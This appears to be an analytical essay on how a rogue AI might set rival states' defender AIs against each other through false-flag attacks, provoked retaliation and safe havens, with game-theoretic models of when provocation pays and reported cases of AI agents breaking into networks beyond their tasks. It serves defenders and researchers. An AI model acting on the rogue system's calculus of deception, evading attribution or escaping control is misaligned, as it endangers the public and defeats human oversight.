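# Rogue AI systems exploiting mutual suspicion among rival defenders

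## The danger and the terms needed to discuss it

States and companies can use AI systems to guard computer networks against hostile software, including hostile AI. Rival owners may each suspect that the other's defensive system is really a weapon, and an AI system outside anyone's control could exploit that suspicion. The problem belongs partly to computer security and partly to international relations theory. In the latter field, writers on nuclear strategy were already discussing around 1960 how a third party might set two powers against each other.

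In a hypothetical case, the control software at forty substations of a power company stops responding one January night, and 300,000 homes lose electricity. By morning the engineers know that a program came in from abroad, deleted files on several hundred machines and locked the operators out. Its methods resemble those of an AI system that a neighbouring country, a rival for decades, uses to hunt hostile software. The neighbour denies any part in it. Its government may be lying and may have ordered the attack. Its system may have malfunctioned, perhaps while chasing a real intruder over the border. Or another AI, one that nobody controls, may have done the damage and made it look like the neighbour's work. The ministers who meet at noon cannot tell which of these happened. If the neighbour ordered the attack, doing nothing may invite another. If its system malfunctioned, a telephone call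 might settle the matter. If another AI staged the attack, a counterattack would help it, and the two governments ought to be hunting it together.

A *rogue AI* is an AI system pursuing its own ends outside the control of any person, firm or state. An AI directed by criminals or an intelligence service is not rogue, however much harm it does, because someone could still call it off. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor that existing doctrine overlooks, because defence planners have prepared for states and human groups. A *defender AI* is an AI system that a state or firm runs to detect, block or remove hostile AI systems and intrusions; the neighbour has one, and the power company may well have one. A *false flag* is an act that its author arranges to look like someone else's. *Attribution* means judging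 who was behind an incident and with what confidence; at noon on that January day, the ministers have a suspect but very little confidence in that judgement.

One hope is that defender AIs will notice and contain a rogue system, because it will be one among a great many and the people who control the others will have every reason to stop it. The online essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* says the answer depends on what the rogue system is up against. Against humans alone, a rogue superintelligence could wait and find a plan, such as to "turn us against each other". The outcome is less clear if there are other capable AIs, and in the essay's scenario people had made the mistake of switching them off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that there may be no way to regain control after the release of a single powerful system. But the system it describes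 can copy itself into scattered data centres, steal money as North Korea's hackers do and eventually take over robots. Having many defender AIs could help a lot against a weaker system.

The hope depends on the defenders fighting the rogue AI rather than one another. Many defender AIs would have many owners, and some of those owners are enemies. A plan to turn people against each other might work just as well if each of them commanded a defender AI, and perhaps better, since they could then do each other more harm.

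### Why a defender can look like a weapon

The political scientist John Herz coined the term *security dilemma* in 1950 for a situation in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Most later writers start from Robert Jervis's account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis began with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which should alarm only burglars. States seldom have such a harmless option. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off, whatever the British intended.

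Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether anyone can tell the two apart. If a state can protect itself with arms that are plainly useless for attack, the dilemma almost disappears. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the two look the same. A state that only wants to be left alone then has a reason to strike early, and its preparations look like an aggressor's.

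Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon is that it keeps the other side out of your territory without being able to enter theirs. Forts pass, and so does Russia's unusual railway gauge. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can't be used until enemy planes come, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered the battlefield. Jervis knew that diplomats between the world wars had spent a great deal of time on this distinction and had failed to agree on it, but he still thought that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive.

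By that test, a defender AI that repairs its owner's software and turns intruders away at the boundary counts as defensive, like a fort. One that can follow an intruder into a foreign network and remove it there does not, because it must be able to break into that network, take control of machines and delete what it finds, as an attacker would. Only its instructions distinguish it from an attacking system, and its owner can change them in a minute without anyone outside seeing. The early warning Jervis described depends on offensive weapons being slow to acquire and hard to hide, and software of this kind is neither. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may have quite different ideas of who is ahead.

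A government that wants only protection may still have reasons to own tools for breaking into foreign networks. If copies of a rogue AI are running on servers abroad, someone has to remove them there. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives another reason. Defences that rely on machine learning have weaknesses that their makers cannot simply patch, and researchers have found that adapting such a system to one form of deception leaves it open to another. A defender who expects an attack may therefore do best to enter the adversary's network first and learn what is coming. Whatever the motive, the country whose network is entered has good grounds for alarm, because the intrusion may have exposed weak points in its own defences. CSET offers this as a forecast and admits that it is speculative, but the reasoning does not depend on either side acting in bad faith.

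A peaceful owner will also struggle to prove that it is peaceful. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence differ visibly and neither has the advantage. A defender AI that roams abroad does not visibly differ from an offensive one, so it fails the first condition.

Jervis thought the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival that turned out to be hostile. His analysis is more encouraging for states that can absorb a surprise, because they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. The ministers can wait for better evidence if the power company can restore supply by evening, but their suspicion of the neighbour will weigh much more if the outage threatens to spread to hospitals and waterworks.

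### Three ways to exploit the suspicion

In the power company's case, the ministers fear *staged overreach*, in which a rogue AI commits an act that looks like a rival's defender going too far. Getting into a guarded network may be the easier part. The rogue AI must also know enough about the neighbour's defender to make the traces point to it, keep signs of itself out of the evidence, and understand politics well enough to choose damage that people will care about. The imitation would have to be very good to fool investigators with a month to spare and some help from the neighbour, but a cruder one might persuade ministers with four hours and a long list of grievances. The neighbour's defender must also be a believable culprit. Jervis's distinction has a practical use here, because the false evidence would not be believable if everyone knew that the defender could not act outside its own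 network.

Starting *retaliation between defenders* may take less skill. A *provocation* is an act by a third party meant to make two rivals act against each other, and it does not have to involve a disguise. For example, a real defender pursuing a real intruder may do damage in someone else's network. Attribution can then be accurate about which system did the harm and still mislead everyone about why. The rogue AI needs only a rough idea of how the defenders will react. Its provocation leads to continuing retaliation only if the defenders and their owners respond to harm with harm before anyone has checked the facts, and if each response looks to the other side like a new attack. *Automatic responses*, countermeasures that a defender AI takes without a person approving that particular act, make this more likely, since two such systems could attack each other several times before an official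 has read the first alert. If owners let their defenders do no more than block intruders on their own networks, a rogue AI would have very little opportunity to start retaliation this way.

The easiest route for the rogue AI is to survive in *safe havens*, networks or jurisdictions where it can persist because defenders do not act together. It must be able to copy itself, find computers to run on, and pay for or steal access to them. It does not need to deceive governments about each other, because they already distrust each other. This assumes that defenders will not let a rival's system into their networks or share what they know, even against a common enemy.

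Jervis also models that problem with the Stag Hunt, which he took from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all hold their posts, and they all prefer stag to rabbit. But if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing, so each stays only while he trusts the others to stay. He may doubt that another hunter understands the situation, or suspect that another has doubts about a third. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because the hunter who does so looks likely to leave. Clearing a rogue AI out of two countries' networks has the same structure. Both governments prefer the joint operation, but either can wreck it by keeping its defender at home for fear of what the other's defender will do once inside. The governments also risk more than the hunters do, because opening their networks to a rival may expose their secrets.

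The routes can also reinforce one another, and a staged incident can help a rogue AI even if it doesn't start a war. Suppose the ministers stay calm, nobody retaliates, and the investigation gradually ends after a few months. The two countries will still have shut out each other's defenders in the meantime, and a rogue AI on servers in either country will be safer than it was in December.

### From catalytic war to rogue AI

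Provoking wars between other countries is an old practice. The international relations theorist John Mearsheimer calls it "bait and bleed". One of his examples is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains for a way to push Vienna and Berlin into the affairs of revolutionary France. Nuclear weapons made the practice more dangerous, and strategists began to write about *catalytic war*, a war between two powers that a third party sets off. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and is left unchanged.

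The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that wars are caused by decisions, which accidents, false alarms or mischief can at most trigger. They will trigger a decision for war only if both sides believe that striking first brings an enormous advantage. Each side then also has to worry about the other's fear of being attacked. A country whose forces can survive a surprise attack can wait and investigate, and its rival, knowing this, can be calmer too. Herman Kahn, a strategist who later helped found the Hudson Institute, described the same mechanism in a 1960 passage that Wohlstetter reprints in *Herman Kahn* (2010). He warned that when both sides are vulnerable to a first strike, even a minor crisis may set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", which may itself lead to war.

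Schelling's point also applies to defender AIs. But if a defender responds automatically, someone already made the decision he wanted to constrain when they wrote its response rules, perhaps months earlier and without any particular incident in mind.

Two years later Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, asked what would follow if many more countries had nuclear weapons. In one scenario, missiles from a submarine destroy two of a nation's cities, and the nation must decide how to react when several countries own submarines of that type. Kahn saw that an obvious suspect makes matters worse, since a third power can attack more safely when everyone will blame somebody else. This is most of the present problem, because two rivals who suspect each other supply any third party with a culprit in advance. Kahn also expected "arranged accidents", in which a large power fakes a missile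 launch by a small one as an excuse to disarm it. By then the subject had its own theoretical article, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962).

No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, and for decades many people thought the idea unworkable, partly because a small group was so unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, revived the idea. His paper *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) argued that a third party no longer needs a bomb of its own if it can distort what the nuclear powers believe about each other. A shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point opens with an episode from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too, and Israel's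 defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction. The episode supports Johnson's argument up to a point, because a crude fake drew a veiled nuclear threat from a senior minister, but a simple denial was enough to resolve the matter.

In one of Johnson's scenarios, a non-state group carries out a false-flag cyber operation against two nuclear states at once, which he calls a "double-sided" attack. Each state concludes that the other did it. One strikes first because it expects worse to come, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked. Johnson thinks leaders in a crisis would tend to believe the worst and check too little. But he allows that such a crisis could end better if technical analysis exposed the fake or one government reassured the other through a private line. An *incident channel*, an agreed line over which rivals tell each other about AI incidents, would give governments a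 way to offer that reassurance.

The third parties in Johnson's work are states and human groups that use AI as a tool. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, come closer to describing a rogue AI. They warn that advanced AI could spread deception widely, including deception by third parties, and so make war by miscalculation more likely. They also warn that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. They treat these as separate dangers. Combining them gives the idea of a rogue AI that exploits rival defenders, in which the system that has escaped control is also the third party deceiving them. The catalyst metaphor fits this case imperfectly, because a catalyst is supposed to survive the reaction unharmed, and an AI that runs in data centres and needs a steady supply of electricity might not survive a major war.

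*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the provocateur is a company. Foreign spy drones approach a robotics firm, which destroys them and then, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. When its own government moves to restrain it, the firm secretly launches a cyberattack on that government, partly as a distraction and partly to stir up hostility towards the foreign country. The government correctly identifies the firm as the attacker, which prevents the war the firm wanted. But the government responds to the firm with military force, and fighting between companies and governments spreads around the world. The scenario is fictional, but it suggests that defenders need to do more than identify the culprit.

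Some analysts doubt that AI makes much difference to the risk of war. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes Zachary Burdette and co-authors, who argue that dystopian visions overstate the danger because decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics. This is a good objection to any account in which one clever forgery leads straight to a major war. It applies less to a few rounds of retaliation between defenders, which may be over before politicians make any decision, and hardly at all to safe havens, where politics is what keeps the defenders from cooperating.

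### What has happened and what is conjecture

AI systems have already broken into outside networks without their makers intending it. OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work, while working on a benchmark test of their hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of another model that attacked a real website because it mistook the site for part of an exercise. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. The company classed this as misalignment, which Fortune (2026) explains as an AI system failing to follow human intentions.

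Misalignment in that sense covers much more than going rogue. The models that entered Hugging Face were still working on a task that people had given them, though in ways their makers had not intended. After the news that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers, the commentator Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the case raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without any political decision. Even if the AI has not gone rogue, a government that tries to find out who ordered such an attack will be looking for an order that nobody gave.

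AI systems have shown that they can break in uninvited, which staged overreach requires. The idea that an AI would do so to turn two rivals against each other is conjecture. In the Hugging Face test and the attack on the mistaken website, the models were trying to get a result in an exercise, and neither account describes a model choosing its victim in order to start a quarrel. The case for expecting such a choice rests on reasoning about third parties that Kahn and Schelling worked out for human governments, and on scenarios that Johnson invented.

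## Assessing when a rogue AI gains from setting defenders against each other

There is no recorded case of a rogue AI provoking two rivals, so any estimate of how likely this is has to start from what the AI would gain and lose by it. Much depends on how the defenders would react. If their ministers would dismiss a staged attack, a rogue AI has little reason to stage one.

### A game between two defenders

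Suppose two governments each own a defender AI, and each must decide whether to strike the other's system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one strikes, it gets 2, because it has removed a possible threat but has also lost a partner and made an enemy, and the government that held back gets 0. If both strike, each gets 1. The numbers are invented, but they are ranked as in Jervis's Stag Hunt.

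If one government believes the other will strike with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 3(1 − *p*), and the expected value of striking is 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Restraint has the higher expected value only if *p* is below one half.

A provocation works by raising *p*. Suppose the ministers put it at 0.40 before the outage. Restraint is then worth 1.80 to them and a strike 1.60, so they hold back. If the outage moves their estimate to 0.55, restraint is worth 1.35 and a strike 1.45, so they attack. If they had started at 0.05, the same 0.15 rise would have taken them to 0.20, where restraint is still worth more than a strike (2.40 against 1.80).

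Even that comparison overstates the provocation's effect, because the same evidence raises suspicion less among people who trust their neighbour. Under Bayes' rule, evidence just strong enough to raise the ministers' estimate from 0.40 to 0.55 would raise it from 0.05 to only about 0.09. A rogue AI therefore has most to gain from rivals who are already close to fighting. An AI race could produce such rivals without the rogue AI's help. Rendall and colleagues point out that fears of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fears are unjustified.

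The limit of one half depends on the payoffs. If a surprise strike would cripple the country, so that wrongly holding back has a payoff of −2 instead of 0, the limit falls to one quarter, and a much weaker provocation is enough. If the power company can restore supply by evening, so that the payoff is 0.5, the limit rises to two thirds, and ministers whose estimate is 0.55 still hold back. Spare transformers can therefore protect a government from provocation as well as a good investigation of who was responsible can.

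### Why a provocation can work in plain sight

So far *p* has been one government's estimate, but its rival is making the same calculation. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, shows how a third party can use this.

In their model, two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Acting hawkishly has a cost, *c*, which differs between leaders and which each keeps private. A hawk who meets a dove gains an advantage, *μ*, and a dove who meets a hawk suffers a harm, *d*. A leader who expects the other to be hawkish with probability *p* therefore gains *μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p* by acting hawkishly rather than dovishly. If *d* is larger than *μ*, this gain rises with *p*, so each side's aggression encourages the other's. Economists call such actions strategic complements.

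The game between the two defenders is one case of this, with *μ* = 1, *d* = 3 and *c* = 2. A government with a cost of 1.2 would strike once *p* passed 0.1, and one with a cost of 2.8 would strike only once *p* passed 0.9. A government with a cost below 1 strikes whatever it expects the other to do, and one with a cost above 3 never strikes. Neither government knows the other's cost. Fear that the other's cost is below 1 pushes governments with costs just above 1 to strike, which gives those with somewhat higher costs a reason to strike too, and so on up the scale.

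Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist with influence in A's country, a "provocateur" who knows A's cost but not B's. The provocateur can only send a public message, and everyone knows that the provocateur wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish.

Provocation works on both leaders because of when the provocateur chooses to act. Stirring up B is a drawback for the provocateur, worth accepting only if A is a "weak moderate", a leader who would keep the peace if left alone but would fight out of fear. B can work this out, so when it sees a provocation, it concludes that A is about to turn hawkish and does the same, unless B is a leader who never would. A foresees B's reaction and fights. Each has judged the other correctly, but both are worse off than if the provocateur had never existed. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because it suggests that A is not a weak moderate, and weak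 moderates are among the leaders who would otherwise have kept the peace.

A and B can't easily agree to ignore a provocation, because each leader wants the other to stand down whatever he plans to do himself, so an appeal for calm doesn't reveal the intentions of the leader making it. A leader who does nothing may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran.

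Their main examples come from South Asia. In late 2001 Pakistan had troops on its Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. That December, militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency, attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved the troops to the Indian border. After the Mumbai attack of 2008, Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI, but tensions still rose.

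In the model, provocation fails when *μ* is larger than *d*, because a leader who expects aggression then does better to back down. Frightening B into a hawkish stance would make A retreat, and the provocateur wants the opposite, so it keeps quiet. Baliga and Sjöström link the two cases to the world wars. In the usual account, mutual fear contributed to the crisis of 1914, while a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler.

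A provocateur's gain also depends on whether it can tell how A will react. If it can't, it may turn B hawkish and leave A peaceful. A rogue AI with no access to a government's internal deliberations would have to guess. Baliga and Sjöström find that an uninformed provocation is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high and may backfire when tension is low, which agrees with the simpler game.

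### Provocation when trust is growing

Rival defenders may be vulnerable to a rogue AI when their relations are improving, as well as when tension is high. The political scientists Kydd and Walter (2002) give reasons to think so in *Sabotaging the Peace*, where they use a model of violence and mistrust between two negotiating sides to explain why extremists manage to wreck some peace processes and not others.

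Each side in such talks fears that the other will not keep its word. When extremists from one side attack, the victims must decide whether the moderates they are negotiating with were unable or unwilling to prevent it. The moderates' failure looks deliberate if they seem strong, but reveals little about their intentions if they seem weak. Kydd and Walter therefore expect extremists to succeed most often when the moderates on their own side appear strong enough to stop them.

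They tested the idea against the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s. Hamas attacked around the signing of agreements in 1993 and 1994, and the talks went on. Most Israelis did not think Yasser Arafat, who barely controlled the territory, could have stopped the bombers. In January 1996 he won the Palestinian election with 88% of the vote. Hamas attacked again within weeks, Israeli support for the peace process dropped sharply, and the Labor government lost the election that May. In a later article, *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Kydd and Walter explain that Arafat's victory had made him look capable of a crackdown, so Israelis took the new attacks as a sign that he was acting in bad faith.

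The pattern fits, but it comes from a handful of episodes in one conflict. By 1996 Arafat's standing had changed, but the bombing had also become much more intense. The pattern has some support from elsewhere. American University (2016) describes research by Michael Findley and Joseph Young, who found that terrorism by fringe groups during civil wars can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull often restart the war.

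If the argument carries over to defender AIs, a government that claims perfect control over its defender will find it harder to convince its neighbours that an outage was an accident. Suppose the ministers think it 40% likely that their neighbour is hostile, and that a hostile neighbour has a 50% chance of causing an outage like January's. A peaceful neighbour might have a 10% chance of causing one by accident if it controls its defender tightly, and a 40% chance if it is careless. After the outage, the ministers should put the chance of hostility at about 77% if they believe the neighbour's control is tight, but only about 45% if they believe it is loose. The figures are made up, but believing that control is tight will raise suspicion as long as tight control makes accidents less likely.

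Kydd and Walter also argue that extremists resort to spoiling when relations between two enemies are improving. In 1979, Iranian radicals seized the American hostages in Tehran three days after Iran's fairly moderate prime minister met the US national security adviser. For a rogue AI, the comparable time would be the weeks before two governments begin a joint search of their networks. The governments have started to cooperate but are hardly friends, and *p* may still be near 0.40. The rogue AI also has more to lose from their cooperation than at any earlier time.

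### When nobody knows the provoker exists

Both theories fit a rogue AI poorly in one respect: they involve a known provocateur, whereas two governments might not know that a rogue AI is at large. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the provocateur and its aims are familiar. Israelis likewise knew that Hamas had planted the bombs, and argued instead about Arafat.

A rogue AI would benefit from its obscurity. If the ministers have never considered one, they can explain staged overreach only by the neighbour's malice or incompetence. Baliga and Sjöström say that provocateurs gain power when others cannot tell their acts from those of a country's leaders. They cite the US naval patrols sent into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether senior US leaders had approved the patrols. With staged overreach, the ministers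 could not tell the AI's acts from the neighbour's, because they would not know that a third party was involved.

But a rogue AI may also need to hide its role more than Hamas or the ISI did. In the model, a provocation carries information because the provocateur sometimes refrains. The provocateur doesn't want B to be hawkish, so it acts only when A is the kind of leader who will respond. A rogue AI that wanted both sides to strike would have no such reason to refrain, so it would act whatever kind of leader A was. Its message would then reveal nothing about A, and a government that knew the source could safely disregard it. Baliga and Sjöström do not discuss this case, but it follows from their point that a message which never varies carries no information. A government could not disregard real damage, such as a blackout, even if it knew the AI had caused it.

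If that is right, governments can weaken future provocations by publicly establishing that a rogue AI exists, even if they cannot trace any incident to it. But any government that did order an attack could then blame the AI.

### The rogue AI's own calculation

A provocation that would work may still not be worth the risk. Put crudely, a rogue AI should provoke if

chance of success × gain > chance of exposure × loss.

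Success means the defenders turn on each other or stop cooperating, and exposure means they discover who was responsible. Their probabilities need not add up to one, because an attempt can fail without anyone tracing it, or succeed and come to light later. Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 4 and the chance of success is 30%. The expected gain is then 0.3, so the provocation is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 7.5%. The table gives this limit on the chance of exposure for other values, with the gain still at 1.

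| Chance of success | Loss of 1 | Loss of 4 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 60% | 15% | 6% |

Nobody knows the true values, so the table can't be used for prediction, but it does show what defenders can change. They can lower the chance of success by being slower to strike, and raise the chance of exposure by investigating better. If a rogue AI would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from success, investigators who catch one provocation in ten are enough to make an attempt with a 30% chance of success not worth making.

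A rogue AI decides whether to provoke conflict between defenders based on its own estimate of how well they can investigate, which may be wrong. If it overrates its ability to hide, it may provoke conflict when doing so is against its own interests. Defenders thus have a reason to let some of their investigative successes be known.

The gain is the most doubtful part of this assessment, because conflict may not help a rogue AI at all. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers whether wars other than those between great powers make misaligned systems more likely to be deployed and more harmful once deployed. The paper describes this as the most speculative of its three hypotheses, because there is little direct evidence on how conflict affects the loss of control over AI.

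### Reasons for a rogue AI to hold back

War could destroy the data centres that a rogue AI runs on, which gives it a good reason not to provoke a nuclear exchange, at least while it needs people to keep the power on. That reason would weaken if the AI could do without them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI bent on preserving itself might find it rational to end its dependence on humans altogether, and that it could run as many copies of itself as its computing resources allowed, and perhaps control robots. Such an AI would have less to fear from a war, but also less need to start one. While it still depends on people, a rogue AI can profit from much smaller quarrels, such as one that leads defenders to cancel a joint search, without putting any data centre at risk. But it may not be able to keep the quarrel small, because it can start a round of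 retaliation without having any means of stopping it.

Exposure could also unite the rogue AI's enemies by giving them a common threat and a new grievance, which is why the example sets the loss at four times the gain. But the loss will be that large only if the rivals agree on what they have found. If investigators in one country announce that a rogue AI caused the blackout, the other may suspect a cover story, and some ministers won't want to take back what they have said in public. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, exposing the robotics firm leads only to more fighting. If the rivals could not act together even on solid proof, the loss might be nearer one times the gain than four, and the highest chance of exposure the AI could accept would rise to 30%.

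The strongest reason for a rogue AI not to provoke defenders is that it may gain more by hiding. A provocation makes investigators look closely at networks they had been ignoring, which may include the ones the AI is running on. If it can gain 0.2 by quietly copying itself and gathering money, and would have to give that up to provoke, then only 0.1 of the expected 0.3 gain from provocation is left to offset the risk. The highest chance of exposure it should accept then drops from 7.5% to 2.5%. If the quiet gain is 0.3 or more, provocation is never worthwhile. A rogue AI with plenty of time and a safe haven should usually leave the defenders alone, which is one reason why a long period without incidents is weak evidence that no rogue AI exists.

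*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes, however, that an AI that knows a new version will replace it may feel pressed to act without being certain its plan will work. The same would hold for an AI that expects a joint search to find it next month. It then gains little by hiding and loses less by being exposed, since it expects exposure anyway. Kydd and Walter's spoilers strike at about the same point, but they do so because an agreement is close. Just before defenders begin to work together, they therefore have the most reason to be suspicious of an outrage that would divide them.

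### Whether a bargain would pay better

A rogue AI might also reveal itself and offer terms, such as useful work in exchange for a guaranteed supply of computing power. The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines that possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining theory of war, which tries to explain why wars happen even though fighting is wasteful. Suppose two sides have equal chances of winning a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

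Two sides may fight rather than bargain because they disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between humans and AIs, because there has been no such war to learn from, test scores are a poor guide to performance in a conflict, and both sides have reason to bluff. The sides may also fight because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. An AI that is growing more powerful may want better terms later, which gives humans a reason to attack while they can still win. The most important terms make this problem worse because they affect each side's future bargaining power. An AI that accepts an off-switch or stops improving itself will be weaker in every later round of bargaining. If humans drop these demands, they will be the weaker side in those rounds.

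Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit their wars by tacitly agreeing on a conspicuous line, such as a coastline or the ban on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no territory, cities or civilians, so both sides might have no similar line to respect. Goldstein's argument concerns AIs roughly as powerful as humanity and sets aside far stronger systems, which would have no need to bargain with people.

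So bargaining is a less reliable alternative to provocation than it first appears. A hidden AI would also reveal its existence by making an offer, whereas provocation only risks exposure. Bargaining makes more sense for an AI that the defenders have already found, or for one that approaches a single government in secret. A government frightened enough of its rival might accept the AI's help, and the AI would then have benefited from their mutual suspicion without staging a provocation.

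### Whether expected sabotage makes staged sabotage believable

The ministers have had to judge whether the neighbour would really do such a thing. That would be easier if states openly threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, as *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of what it builds, so they will disable the project before it is finished. Because sabotage is fairly easy, the paper argues that states are already in this position and need only recognise it. Fear of sabotage should then discourage reckless projects.

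They describe a ladder of measures that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with training data. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them.

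MAIM could reduce the number of rogue AIs, because some of the projects most likely to lose control of their systems would never be completed. But if a rogue AI did escape, rivals would already have reason to suspect each other. Each would have a known motive for sabotage, suitable tools and a habit of using the quieter ones without admitting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* observes that training runs have unpredictable outcomes even without bugs, which helps saboteurs hide. This unpredictability also means that an ordinary failure can look like sabotage. If some of the forty substations in January's outage had supplied a large data centre, the outage would have matched a step on MAIM's escalation ladder, and the ministers would have had a motive to attribute to their suspect.

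States that expect sabotage are therefore more likely to believe that staged sabotage is real. Whether this also makes staged sabotage more dangerous depends on how victims react. MAIM rests on the hope that a state threatened with sabotage will give up the race. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, aggression would then make the other side back down, and provocation would fail. If the victim instead sabotages the rival's projects in return, aggression leads to more aggression, and a third party can exploit this by staging an attack. Nobody knows which reaction to expect. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the question of how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be but does not settle it.

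Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of something worse. This would help when a rival really is responsible. A government can use an agreed ladder to judge how seriously to take an attack, but not to identify who carried it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the main parties already believe in it, and that there may always be someone "who doesn't get the word". A government that had never accepted the arrangement would treat sabotage, staged or real, as plain aggression.

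MAIM gives a rogue AI a reason for caution, since retaliation would hit data centres first. Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose inspections to help states distinguish threatening projects from data centres that only run services for the public, which could make it harder to stage an attack. If a rival's inspectors have found only a consumer service, such as a shopping assistant, in a data centre, that rival has little motive to sabotage it, and a staged attack there would persuade fewer people.

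## Identifying who was behind an incident

After the January outage, the ministers' investigators have to establish which machines did the damage, who or what controlled those machines, and whether anyone ordered it. Answering one of these questions may reveal little about the next. If the engineers prove that the neighbour's defender deleted the files, they still haven't shown that the neighbour's government wanted it to.

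### The explanations to keep open

Investigators who start with one suspect tend to find evidence against it, so they should list the alternatives before anyone looks at the code. The January outage has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What would point to it | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's government ordered the attack | Weeks of preparation; damage that fits a wider plan | Stolen or copied tools; old grievances |
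| The neighbour's defender exceeded its orders | Damage along the path of a real intruder; surprise among the neighbour's officials | A guilty government may plead malfunction |
| Someone hijacked the defender | An earlier break-in to its control system; commands from unfamiliar places | Most of the evidence is in the neighbour's hands |
| A criminal, another state or a careless company did it | A ransom demand, stolen data or links to earlier cases | Criminals may work for a government |
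| A rogue AI did it | Computers obtained by theft; no trace of anyone giving instructions | An AI with an owner can look the same to its victim |

Comparing code may show that the neighbour's defender was involved, but not whether it was obeying its owner, exceeding its orders or obeying someone who had broken into it, because the same software would leave much the same traces in each case. Timing is more useful, because a government that wanted a blackout would probably have studied the substations for weeks, whereas a defender chasing an intruder would have arrived shortly after the intruder did. But states routinely spy on each other's power grids, so signs of earlier reconnaissance don't prove that anyone ordered this attack.

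Tracing the incident to a criminal gang wouldn't necessarily clear the neighbour either. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that many cybercriminals live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, that the host government may direct them, and that some are state hackers earning money on the side.

To show that an AI was rogue, investigators must establish that nobody was in charge of it, which is hard to prove. Human supervision sometimes leaves a pattern. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Claude, the company's AI model, but approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and testing a weakness, and a person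 then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Pauses before the most serious steps probably mean that a person is supervising the operation, but an AI that never pauses may still have an owner, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

### From the damaged machines to a judgement

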